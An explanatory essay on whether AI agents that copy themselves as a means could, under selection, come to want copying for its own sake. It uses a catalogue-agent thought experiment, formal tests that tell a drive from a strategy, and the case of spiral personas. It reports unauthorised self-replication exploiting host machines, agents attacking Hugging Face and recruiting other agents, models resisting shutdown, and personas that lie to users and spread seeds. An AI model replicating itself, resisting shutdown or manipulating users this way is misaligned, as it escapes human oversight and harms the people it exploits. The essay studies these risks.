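# How copying oneself as a means could become an end in itself under selection

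## Copying as a means and copying as an end

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to bring about something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and their children's well-being is a terminal one. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued that an artificial agent (today usually a large language model that can use tools and take actions) would have instrumental reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and make copies of itself, whatever its terminal goal was.

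An agent may copy itself to serve some goal, and its copies may make further copies. Some of these differ slightly from their parents, and those most inclined to copy themselves, for whatever reason, tend to leave the most successors. After enough rounds, the agents might come to want copying as an end in itself and no longer have the original goal.

Suppose a small linguistics institute gives an agent one job, keeping an accurate catalogue of endangered languages, and the agent adopts this as its terminal goal. Accurate cataloguing is then the original goal, meaning the terminal goal of the first agent in a line of copies, the goal that agent's copying was meant to serve.

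### Why agents with different goals would make copies

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to copy itself if copies would mean more chess. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, had earlier given two reasons why copies help. First, if a disk failure stops one agent, a copy in another building can continue the work, so the agent should also keep its copies in different places. Second, copies can get more done, since ten catalogue agents can read ten archives at once. Omohundro noted that this second benefit depends on exactly how the goal is formulated. For example, an agent whose goal was to do all the cataloguing itself would gain nothing from a copy's work.

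An agent can get much the same benefits from what Omohundro called proxy agents, which are other systems that promote its goal. For example, winning over the agent that runs a university's sound archive may help the catalogue as much as installing a copy there. "Spreading" covers both copying oneself and winning others over, and it is instrumental when an agent does it because it serves the original goal.

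The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed the general point into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed copying under two of these intermediate goals rather than as a separate one. The first is keeping one's goals intact. A program that can make exact duplicates of itself has little reason to stay on one particular machine, and its survival may largely mean the survival of its goal. The second is acquiring resources. Launching a single self-reproducing space probe could open up a large part of the universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about its home planet.

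An agent may still have reason to spread after it finishes its job. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. Once it had them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, even though each recount would be worth less than the last, as long as it had nothing better to do. The goal of an accurate catalogue is open-ended in the same way, so an enormous population of catalogue agents doesn't by itself prove that their goal has changed.

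None of this makes copying inevitable. Machines cost money, and Bostrom noted that expansion may not be worthwhile where rivals already hold the resources. Fourie (2025), whose survey of this literature in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* includes "self-proliferation", called the empirical evidence on instrumental goals limited. There is some evidence about copying in particular. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted, and others in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. These tests show that the systems can copy themselves, but provide much less evidence about what the copying was for.

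The word "drive" can mislead here. Omohundro used it for instrumental tendencies that an agent will act on unless something contradicts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner tug, and nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though doing so is instrumentally useful to nearly everybody. A terminal drive to spread is much stronger than Omohundro's drives. It is a motive to make more copies or converts that persists when doing so no longer serves any other goal.

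The same reasoning that leads an agent to copy itself also gives it reason to protect its copies' goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that an agent that subtly changed its own goals might behave badly, by the standards of its present goals, for the rest of its future. His example was a book-loving agent that comes to want to burn books. Bostrom went further and ranked keeping one's terminal goals intact as in a sense more fundamental than survival. He allowed for exceptions, such as people who choose to have a child expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they do not yet. Ordinarily, though, an agent would resist such changes. The first catalogue agent would consider a world full of copies with no interest in languages a failure, and would try to prevent it.

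Even when an agent copies itself only as a means to its goal, a copy may want something slightly different. Omohundro expected that an agent with many copies would still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

### The catalogue agent at generation 0 and generation 50

At generation 0, one agent runs on one server. It estimates that the backlog of field recordings would take it several years, so it obtains three more machines, installs a copy of itself on each and gives each copy an archive to read. Every night the four merge their entries and resolve contradictions. When an archive yields nothing new, the agent shuts down the copy reading it and returns the machine.

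Now suppose the claim comes true, and at generation 50 the agents occupy thousands of machines. They put most of their effort into finding more machines, improving their installer and persuading other agents to join. The catalogue still exists, but no agent has corrected an entry for many generations. Perhaps each copy carries the file only because some hosts require agents to have a stated purpose. The agents would go on copying themselves as before even if the catalogue were perfect and needed no more work.

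The agents could also have come to fill those thousands of machines in two other ways. In the first, they still care about the catalogue, and they run on so many machines because the world holds a great many recordings. In the second, no agent wants to spread, but the installer comes bundled with popular software and people copy it without noticing. Here transmissibility has grown, which is how readily a pattern gets copied, whether or not anything wants it copied. In neither case do the agents have a new desire, as they do in generation 50 of the previous paragraph.

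Fourie's Aristotelian terms show how large this change would be. An oak reproduces by nature. A bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, and Fourie places AI systems in the same category as the bed. At generation 0, the agents copy themselves to serve a purpose that the institute imposed. By generation 50, they would have become more like oaks in this one respect. Fourie treats instrumental goals as manageable consequences of imposed ends, and does not argue that this change happens.

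### What selection needs

The supposed cause of the change is selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies become a larger share of the population. A lineage is an agent together with its copies, their copies and so on. Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies, compared with its rivals. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze (2026) counts only viable offspring, meaning those that can themselves reproduce. By that measure, a catalogue agent that installs a hundred copies on machines they cannot copy themselves out of has a fitness of zero.

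Selection can occur outside biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for it from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. Hendrycks calls the second condition retention, and biologists call it inheritance. It doesn't require exact copying, which is why ideas can evolve. How the conditions apply to an AI agent depends on what is being copied.

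| What passes on | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, copied exactly | None between parent and copy; only between models that already differ | Complete | Some weight files run on more machines than others |
| A fine-tuned descendant (a copy with further training) | Comes from the new training data and training goals | Most behaviour carries over, some changes | Developers or agents build on some versions and drop others |
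| A prompt or memory file | Comes from every edit, summary or rewrite | The next agent loads the file, though another model may read it differently | Agents and users pass some files on more often |

An exact copy of the weights is the easiest kind of copy to make and the least able to evolve. As Hintze points out, a model that reproduces by copying its own file replicates but produces no variation. Selection could still favour some lineages over others if they differed to begin with, but copying would add no new differences for it to act on. An agent usually depends on more than its weights, however. Two catalogue agents with identical weights may carry different memory files, and if those files shape what the agents pursue, selection has variation to act on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want audits to cover the whole system, including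 its prompts, memories, tools and small add-on sets of weights, and want auditors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

Hintze has shown variation and inheritance in very small language models. The models had roughly a million parameters and did nothing except write out a 1,791-byte program that trained their successor. In each of three generations, Hintze sampled 20 offspring; 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. When he padded the program with comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless error appeared in one word and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it. These models had no goal that could be displaced, so the experiment is relevant to the conditions for selection but not to motives.

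What selection favours depends on who or what decides which variants get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. If the institute's staff keep the copies with the fewest wrong entries and delete the rest, selection works for the original goal. If the surviving copies are those that get hold of machines, selection may work against that goal. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from the expectation that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow.

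Researchers disagree about how long that will last. *The Selfish Machine*, which is largely critical of Hendrycks, accepts that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger, but only if they go feral, reproducing without human supervision. In a commentary, Boudry wrote that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AIs are to reproducing this way. Müller and colleagues stood by their warning in their reply, but granted that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

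### Learning and selection

A population of catalogue agents can come to care more about spreading in two ways. The first is learning, in which individual agents change. For example, an agent spends months acquiring machines, succeeds, and ends up valuing the acquisition itself. In the second, no agent's values change, but the agents that valued spreading more from the start leave more copies.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify applying Darwinian ideas outside biology, separates the two. Let *z* be how much an agent values spreading for its own sake, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ*z* inside the last term is the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. From one generation to the next, average *z* changes by

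$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term, selection, is positive when agents that value spreading more also leave more copies. The second term covers whatever makes copies differ from their parents, including copying errors and learning.

Suppose a population has two agents, one with *z* = 0 and one with *z* = 1, so its average is 0.5. If the indifferent agent leaves two faithful copies and the keen one leaves three, the next generation's average is 3/5, or 0.6, and the whole rise comes from the first term. Suppose instead that each leaves two faithful copies, but the indifferent agent's copies then learn to place a little value on spreading, which raises their *z* to 0.2. The average is again 0.6, but the whole rise comes from the second term. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases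 apart, but the remedies differ, because changing what agents learn from their work would help only in the second case.

In animals the two processes stay mostly separate, because offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but in AI they can combine. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls selection among existing models or agents Darwinian, and uses Lamarckian for cases where later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Hintze describes copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy as "Lamarckian self-modification", which he discussed but did not test. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary adds that evolvable AI could improve by design, without having to wait for a useful accident. A catalogue agent that learned to value new machines could write that value into its memory file, and all its copies would start with it. Selection would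 then multiply a variant that learning had produced.

### The claim in four steps

Stated in full, the claim is a chain:

1. Spreading begins as a means. The first agent copies itself, or wins others over, because this serves the original goal.
2. Variants arise that value spreading more, and some of them value it apart from the original goal.
3. Selection favours those variants, so they become a larger share of the population.
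4. The original goal is displaced: it no longer guides what most of the agents do.

Any of the four steps can fail while the others hold. The instrumental case supports only the first. For variants to arise, a means has to become an end, either through a copying error or through what Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call intrinsification, the process by which an instrumental goal becomes a terminal one. Variants also require imperfect copying, and selection may itself remove the imperfection. In one of Hintze's experiments, in which tiny models copied and altered their own weights, twelve populations independently developed an error that switched off their mutation, and every copy after that was exact. A lineage of catalogue agents that stopped mutating early on in this way would keep its original goal.

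Selection acts on how many copies an agent leaves, and an agent that copies itself for the sake of the catalogue might leave just as many as one that copies itself as an end. Hendrycks writes that AIs "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to behave as though they did. The economist Robin Hanson predicts that selection will eventually produce creatures that want descendants as such. His prediction therefore needs an argument that the desire itself brings some advantage over the behaviour alone.

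Displacement does not follow automatically either. When Hintze put only part of a replicator's program under selection, that part adapted and the rest drifted. If the accuracy of the catalogue does not affect how many copies an agent leaves, it would probably decay through similar drift. But if hosts lent machines only to agents whose entries were correct, accuracy would stay under selection, and the population could acquire a terminal drive to spread while its catalogue remained excellent.

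## How to tell a drive to spread from a strategy of spreading

To learn why agents spread, an observer has to see what they do when circumstances change. Even an excellent catalogue of the agents does not show why they spread, and neither does the number of machines they occupy.

### Strategy, drive and transmissible pattern

In 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Interactive Alignment* (2026), one agent reasoned that it should use a shared message board to recruit other agents and divide the work among them. On that account, the spreading was instrumental, since the agent sought recruits to help with the attack.

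An agent with a terminal drive to spread may look no different from one that spreads as a strategy while copies are still useful. For example, if extra copies help with compiling a catalogue, an agent devoted to the catalogue and an agent that simply wants more copies may both spend the day looking for machines to copy themselves onto. One agent can also have both motives, as a shopkeeper may enjoy selling and also need the money.

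A merely transmissible pattern has no goals. When the catalogue agents' installer comes bundled with popular software, for example, people copy the software for reasons other than spreading the installer. Real cases can combine transmissible text with deliberate spreading. On the message board, agents in later evaluations read old posts and adopted goals and information from them, and at least one agent using the board was recruiting on purpose. The incident reports do not suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself.

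### Three tests

A small model makes the tests exact. Let *n* be the number of copies, *G*(*n*) the value of the catalogue they produce, and *c* the cost of running each copy, all in the same units. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to copies as such. The agent chooses *n* to maximise

$$U(n) = (1-\alpha)\,G(n) + \alpha n - c n$$

An agent with *α* = 0 spreads only as a means. An agent with any *α* above 0 has a terminal drive to spread, though perhaps a weak one.

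**The severed-link test** cuts the connection between spreading and the original goal. The institute might tell its agents that a different body has taken over the catalogue and will never accept another entry from them. More copies would then add nothing to *G*. Agents with *α* = 0 stop copying themselves and return their machines, while agents with *α* greater than *c* keep copying. Psychologists have run similar tests on animals by cutting the link between an act and its outcome.

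The test can tell a drive from a strategy only if the agents believe that copying no longer serves any of their other goals. Agents that doubt the announcement, or expect the institute to change its mind, have reason to keep their machines in reserve. A weak drive will not show if copying takes many resources, so the tester should make it take almost none. The tester also has to rule out every other use for copies, because they help with so many goals. Suppose the agents had stopped caring about languages and now wanted to please their hosts, who like having many agents around. They would keep spreading after the catalogue closed and would seem to want copies for their own sake, although they were making them to please their hosts.

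**The trade-off test** asks whether an agent will give up some of its original goal for more copies. A host offers to run *m* extra copies if the agent deletes catalogue entries worth *g*. The agent accepts if *αm* is greater than (1 − *α*)*g*. At *α* = 0.1, it accepts only if offered more than nine copies per unit of catalogue lost, so a refusal may only mean that the offer was too low. The host must also bar the new copies from cataloguing. Otherwise, an agent that values only the catalogue might delete a few entries in exchange for a hundred copies, then use them to restore what it deleted.

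In **the satiation test**, the experimenter waits for extra copies to become useless without anyone's intervention. Once each archive has a reader and several agents have checked every entry, another copy adds almost nothing, so agents that spread only for the catalogue should stop. But a catalogue agent could keep adding checkers for the tiny remaining benefit long after a person would have stopped, just as Bostrom's agent kept recounting its 32 paperclips to gain a little more certainty each time. Each copy therefore has to take more resources than that benefit is worth, but few enough that an agent with a weak drive to spread would still make it.

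| | Link severed | More copies offered at the catalogue's expense | Extra copies add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental spreading | Stops | Refuses | Stops |
| Terminal drive to spread | Continues | Accepts if the offer is large enough | Continues |
| Merely transmissible pattern | Continues while people still have reasons to copy it | Nobody to make the offer to | Continues while people still have reasons to copy it |

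The installer and the agents with a drive to spread give the same results when the link is cut and when copies stop adding anything. A tester can tell them apart by blocking the usual route. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) discusses Ernest Nagel's proposal that goal-directed systems can be recognized by their ability to reach the same end by different paths and to adjust when something disturbs them. If the makers of the popular software drop the installer, it stops spreading, whereas agents with a drive to spread would look for another way onto people's machines.

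### When the tests fail

All three tests need a situation in which more copies and a better catalogue come apart. Suppose they never do, because hosts lend machines only to accurate agents and every new machine comes with a fresh box of recordings. If each copy always adds exactly one unit to the catalogue, then *G*(*n*) = *n*, and the agent's objective becomes

$$U(n) = (1-\alpha)n + \alpha n - cn = (1-c)n$$

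The weight *α* no longer affects the choice, so an agent that cares only about languages and an agent that cares only about copies now choose identically. An observer could tell them apart only once the recordings ran out and their choices began to differ.

Christopher Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, describes the same problem for survival. An agent that values its continued existence and an agent that needs to exist to collect rewards can behave almost identically. Altman proposed encoding records of agents' behaviour in a statistical model and measuring how tightly the parts of the encoding were bound together. This measure separated the two types perfectly in the main evaluation, on simple simulated agents whose objectives Altman knew in advance. But it also wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents, and it resisted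 mimicry only partly. Because the method relies on recorded behaviour, it can detect differences that a human observer would miss, but it cannot distinguish agents whose records are identical.

Tests on today's language models have not yet made this distinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, one of which put 16 major models in crises where they faced shutdown. Some models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios left a harmful act as the only way to protect the model's goal, and some models reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenarios.

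### Spiral personas

A harder case arose outside the laboratory. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which described what Lopez called spiral personas. These were characters, played by language models, that talked at length about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Many of their users ended up posting "seeds", short prompts that evoked similar personas in other people's chatbots. The personas multiplied, but it is unclear whether any user, model or persona had that as a goal.

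Lopez was investigating reports of psychosis linked to chatbots, and searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Almost nothing fitted the pattern before January 2025. A few cases followed, and then a surge at the start of April, most of it involving OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez suspected an update of 27 March, because the surge began weeks before OpenAI released the flattering version of the model that many people blamed, in late April.

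In a typical case, a user reported that an AI had "awakened", sometimes after pasting in a seed. The user and the persona, who called themselves a dyad, then posted a manifesto about AI sentience to forums, and the account's earlier interests faded from its posts. Many dyads then started a project. Some wrote and tested new seeds. Others made "spores", files that described one persona so that a user could restore it later, and usually kept them private. Others founded forums, campaigned for AI rights, or wrote long treatises, many of them explicitly meant for the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, they produced this kind of persona about half the time.

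It is hard to say how common this was. Lopez found people through their public posts, so a persona whose user never posted about it had little chance of entering the sample. Personas that led to posting would look typical even if they were a small minority. One person decided which accounts fitted the pattern, and no second reader checked those decisions. Lopez also found few transcripts, and without them an outsider can rarely tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested posting a seed.

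The users certainly had motives. One commenter argued that people who believe a persona is a sentient being in trouble would naturally post on its behalf, and that leaving this out would be like describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed a sense of importance that the personas encouraged, and that a parasite is still a parasite when its host has good intentions. On either view, spreading seems to have been a means for the users, who posted seeds to help someone or to be part of something. Some of them went through a rough severed-link test. Lopez found that users who recovered had most often caught the persona in too blatant a lie, which presumably undermined their reasons for helping it.

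It is harder to say what the personas wanted, if they wanted anything. Lopez considered whether the chatbots had accidentally found a style of conversation that perpetuated itself or the personas were deliberately using people, and thought it was mostly accidental. The personas said they wanted friendship, rights and some continuity beyond the end of a chat. If they meant it, seeds were a means to those things, and Lopez suggested that the personas would stop exploiting users if they had better options, such as their own access to a model through which to talk to one another. Someone could check this with a severed-link test, by giving a persona what it asked for and seeing whether it still urged its user to post seeds, but Lopez did not try this.

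### The text as the replicator

Raymond Douglas argued in *Persona Parasitology* (2026) that the thing to examine is the pattern of information copied from one conversation to the next, rather than the persona. In Douglas's view, this pattern is the parasite, and the chatbot is its host, as is a user under the persona's influence. The pattern is closer to a virus than to a bacterium because it cannot act by itself, and the persona is a symptom that appears when a model runs it.

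If so, a persona's sincere aims are weak evidence of what selection has favoured. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spread because it took over its users' time. Douglas added that personas that seem to suffer, or really do, might spread better because people want to help them. A persona could pass all three tests while the text that produced it kept spreading, because the tests examine the persona's motives and the spreading may depend on the motives of its users.

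Douglas may separate aims from spreading too sharply. What a persona wants affects what it asks its user to do, which affects how many seeds get posted. One commenter thought a persona that knew it was part of a parasite would have an advantage, because it could think about how to spread. That is possible, but a persona that talks about spreading may also put people off.

Douglas used the parasite comparison to make predictions for late 2026. Biologists expect the way a parasite travels to affect how much harm it does. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who is well enough to keep coming back, so selection should favour milder personas. A persona that spreads through Reddit needs the user only long enough to post, and one that spreads through training data needs nothing more from the user once the manifesto is online. Douglas therefore expected distinct strains to appear,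 each suited to one route. At a minimum, seeds would lead to more seeds and spores to more spores. If the personas still looked alike by late 2026, Douglas would count that as evidence against strong selection. Douglas would consider the parasite comparison less useful if single personas kept mixing several routes.

Douglas also expected the personas to converge on whatever survives transmission between models, which meant seeking continuity, arguing for AI rights, spreading seeds and forming close pairs with users. Spirals and alchemical symbols seemed more arbitrary, so Douglas expected them to drift or disappear, but allowed that they might help transmission.

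Another commenter objected that these personas do not evolve in a Darwinian way. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text or earn rewards, and when a company copies the finished weights, the copies contain no errors for selection to act on. This objection is right about the weights but less convincing about seeds, which people can rewrite and repost, so that they vary, resemble the seeds they came from and differ in success.

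Similar personas need not descend from one another. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a similar dispute among researchers on human culture. Memetics explains the spread of ideas by selection among replicators, while cultural attraction theory holds that people's ideas are often alike because people reconstruct what they hear in ways that move it towards the same few forms. GPT-4o may have reshaped conversations in this way. Lopez noticed that the main themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find other people publishing what they had thought were their own insights. If the model turned mystical conversations towards spirals by itself, many similar personas could appear with little copying between them.

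Experiments on similar texts support this explanation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write messages meant to spread between AI agents, and repeatedly kept and revised the ones that spread best. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the selected messages, but also in 96% of the messages the model wrote from scratch under the same instructions. Talk of resonance, echoes and mirrors appeared in 22% of the selected messages and 29% of those written from scratch. Most of the resemblance therefore came from the model's habits, although the themes seemed to help messages spread somewhat. So if spiral personas on different models all came to seek continuity, as Douglas predicted, that alone would not show that selection caused it.

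The same researchers also ran chains of agents that met briefly, passed a message on and kept only their files afterwards. In some chains the message was still spreading just as well after several steps but had lost its ideology. A call for AI rights, for example, became a promise to treat the next mind as real. This looks like what happened to the catalogue by generation 50, but it is poor evidence of a drive to spread, because the agents were following instructions in their own files. When agents with coding work to do failed to pass the message on, it was mostly because they got absorbed in the work and forgot. Agents with a strong terminal drive to spread would have been harder to distract.

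The spiral personas have declined. Lopez saw this begin in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. In February 2026 OpenAI moved to retire the model after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). A commenter on Douglas's post thought that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once the model was gone. A moderator of one forum that used to receive many such posts estimated, without counting, that they had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but none was very successful.

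A pattern that moved easily between models should have survived the loss of one of them better than this one did. The decline suggests that the seeds depended heavily on GPT-4o's own tendencies, which counts against the parasite comparison. The prediction about strains is also hard to judge now that the phenomenon has shrunk, because Douglas had warned that strains would take longer to become visible if it stayed small.

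### Fitness and motive

Some writers would reject the distinction between a drive to spread and a strategy of spreading, because they think everything that lasts is really trying to last. In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone argues that Omohundro and Bostrom have means and ends backwards. An AI that manages someone's schedule must keep existing to do it, and any system that fails to perpetuate itself disappears along with its other goals. Freestone concludes that self-perpetuation is the final goal, if anything is, and that managing the schedule is at best a means to it. Freestone admits that this is tautological, but finds it hard to deny.

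The tautology is hard to deny, but it describes which things remain, not what goals move them. A composer has to stay alive to finish a symphony, but that doesn't mean the composer writes in order to stay alive. Freestone applies the principle to "literally any system or object", which would make granite one of the most successful pursuers of the one true goal, because it lasts for billions of years. When a commenter pointed out that many people want sex without wanting children, Freestone answered that humans would start to disappear if enough people lived that way. That may be true, but it is a prediction about their fitness and does not contradict the commenter's account of their motives.

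Freestone also holds that all goals are to some extent illusory, which is more consistent. Even so, if the institute closed the catalogue, some agents would return their machines and others would look for more, and people who dislike the word "goal" would still need another word for that difference.

Biologists have long had to distinguish fitness from motive. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright had argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lamps. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because of an advantage that goes along with light levels, such as avoiding predators, rather than for constant light itself. The lamps serve as a severed-link test by separating the light from whatever usually comes with it. The plankton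 still follow the light. Similarly, selection could favour accurate catalogue agents because hosts lend them machines, while the agents themselves care only about accuracy.

Biologists often write as if organisms were trying to maximise their fitness, and Okasha defends the practice within limits. In a review with the same title as Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson explains that Okasha accepts such language for the products of selection, provided their traits serve a single overall purpose, but is wary of applying it to selection itself. A biologist can treat a cactus as an agent and its spines as a strategy for survival without supposing that the cactus has a mind. This description is useful because it explains why cacti have spines, but it would not help predict what a cactus would do if spines stopped helping it survive, since a cactus does not choose.

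Jonathan Birch's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, another review of the book, also distinguishes organisms from genes. Animals behave flexibly, so they face something like real choices. A gene does not, and a biologist who writes that a gene "chooses" is describing how one variant became more common than another. A seed prompt is like a gene, and saying that it "wants" to spread is shorthand for saying that people keep posting it. A persona is closer to an animal because it can respond to an obstacle by suggesting something else, so whether it has a drive to spread is at least a sensible question. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has accused biologists who think in terms of agents of "Darwinian paranoia", as *Agential thinking* recounts, though Daniel Dennett complained that he gave little argument for the charge. Readers of Lopez's cases run a similar risk if they assume that every pattern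 that spreads is part of a plot.

An agent that wants copies of itself may not end up with the most. Birch gives an example, originally from the economist Arthur Robson, that also applies to the catalogue agents. Suppose they choose between two kinds of host in every round of copying. On a shared host, one event determines the outcome for the whole lineage, so that every agent leaves nine copies or every agent leaves one, with equal chances. On separate hosts, each agent independently has an even chance of leaving eight copies or one. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible should pick the shared host, where it can expect five rather than 4.5. But over two typical rounds, one good and one bad, a lineage on shared hosts grows ninefold (9 × 1), while a large lineage on separate hosts grows about twentyfold (4.5 × 4.5). Selection would favour the agents that chose separate hosts,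 whatever their reason, even though each could expect fewer copies per round.

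## How a means becomes an end in a mind or an organisation

Selection can multiply a terminal drive to spread only after some agent has acquired one. The first such agent could come from a copying error or, more ordinarily, from a change in what an agent wants. Philosophers and psychologists have long described how people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only because it was useful.

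### Money, the sea and an unwanted child

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. Money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades. Mill explained that money helps to satisfy almost every desire, so people come to associate it with satisfaction itself. He gave the same explanation for the love of power and fame, although he thought these also bring some pleasure directly.

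If Mill was right, the means most likely to become ends are those that help with nearly everything. Omohundro and Bostrom expect nearly every agent to use these same means. A catalogue agent might make copies to read archives, check entries and negotiate with hosts, so copying would come before almost every success it had.

Mill thought such a change could be good. He thought people first practise virtue because it brings pleasure or prevents pain, and he wanted them to come to love it for itself. He also tolerated the love of money and power, up to the point where it did more harm than good.

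But Mill's miser may not want money for its own sake in the strict sense. Mill held that people desire only happiness, and that money can become part of a person's happiness. The miser is pleased to own it and unhappy without it. G. E. Moore complained in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill had plainly contradicted himself by saying both that people desire only pleasure and that they desire money for itself. Whoever is right, the miser's pleasure complicates the severed-link test. If every shop closed for good, he might go on hoarding and so appear to have a terminal goal. But he might soon give up hoarding if it stopped pleasing him, which would suggest that the pleasure had sustained the motive all along.

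Mill also described a route that doesn't depend on pleasure. He wrote that the will begins as a product of desire but can come under the control of habit. People then keep doing things they no longer desire, or desire only because they are used to doing them.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that an adult motive can become completely independent of the motive it grew out of, as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed. Any remaining bond between the two motives is "historical, not functional". His examples included a man who goes to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money.

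Allport's best example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in her old age. With practice she comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. None of her original motives now gives her a reason to care for him, and some give her a reason to stop. Allport offered the case as common experience, not as a study of a particular person. A hidden reward could also explain it, because the mother may have enjoyed the child's company from early on, just as the sailor may have liked the sea from his first voyage.

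Allport also had some experimental evidence. In one study, Willard Olson put collodion, which dries to a film, on the ears of rats, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, Olson could find no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Allport conceded that the experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent.

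The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to this kind of theory. If using a means can turn it into a motive, the skills people use most should drive them hardest, yet nobody feels an ever-growing urge to get dressed. Allport answered that only unfinished skills have driving power. A toddler who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Lasting interests such as art or science keep their force because nobody completes them.

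Installing a copy is a routine that an agent could soon perfect, and by Allport's reasoning it should then become uninteresting, as getting dressed does for people. Enlarging the population could remain interesting, because a larger one is always possible. If Allport's account applied to artificial agents at all, an interest in growth would therefore be a greater worry than an interest in the act of copying.

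### How value passes back to an earlier step

Mill's association has a more exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes methods that update one estimate partly from other estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. The simplest rule is

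$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the agent's current estimate of how much reward will follow from situation *s*. The agent moves to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r* on the way, which may be zero. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the amount by which things turned out better or worse than the agent expected. The learning rate *α* sets how far the agent corrects its estimate each time. (It has nothing to do with the *α* that stood for the weight on copies in the earlier model.)

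Suppose a catalogue agent finds a machine, installs a copy of itself on it and gets a reward of 1 when the copy finishes an archive. Let *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 1, and let all values start at zero. In the first round, the value of finding a machine stays at zero because the agent does not yet value having installed a copy. The reward then raises the value of having installed a copy to 0.1. In the second round, the value of finding a machine rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After 100 rounds both values are almost 1, even though the agent has never received a reward at the moment it finds a machine.

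The institute then closes the catalogue, and the reward stops. Each unrewarded round cuts the value of an installed copy by a tenth, so after 22 rounds it has fallen to about 10% of its starting value (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

| | Value of having found a machine | Value of having installed a copy |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 rewarded round | 0 | 0.10 |
| After 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| After 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| After 22 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
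| After 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 rounds after the reward stops | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 50 rounds after the reward stops | 0.03 | 0.01 |

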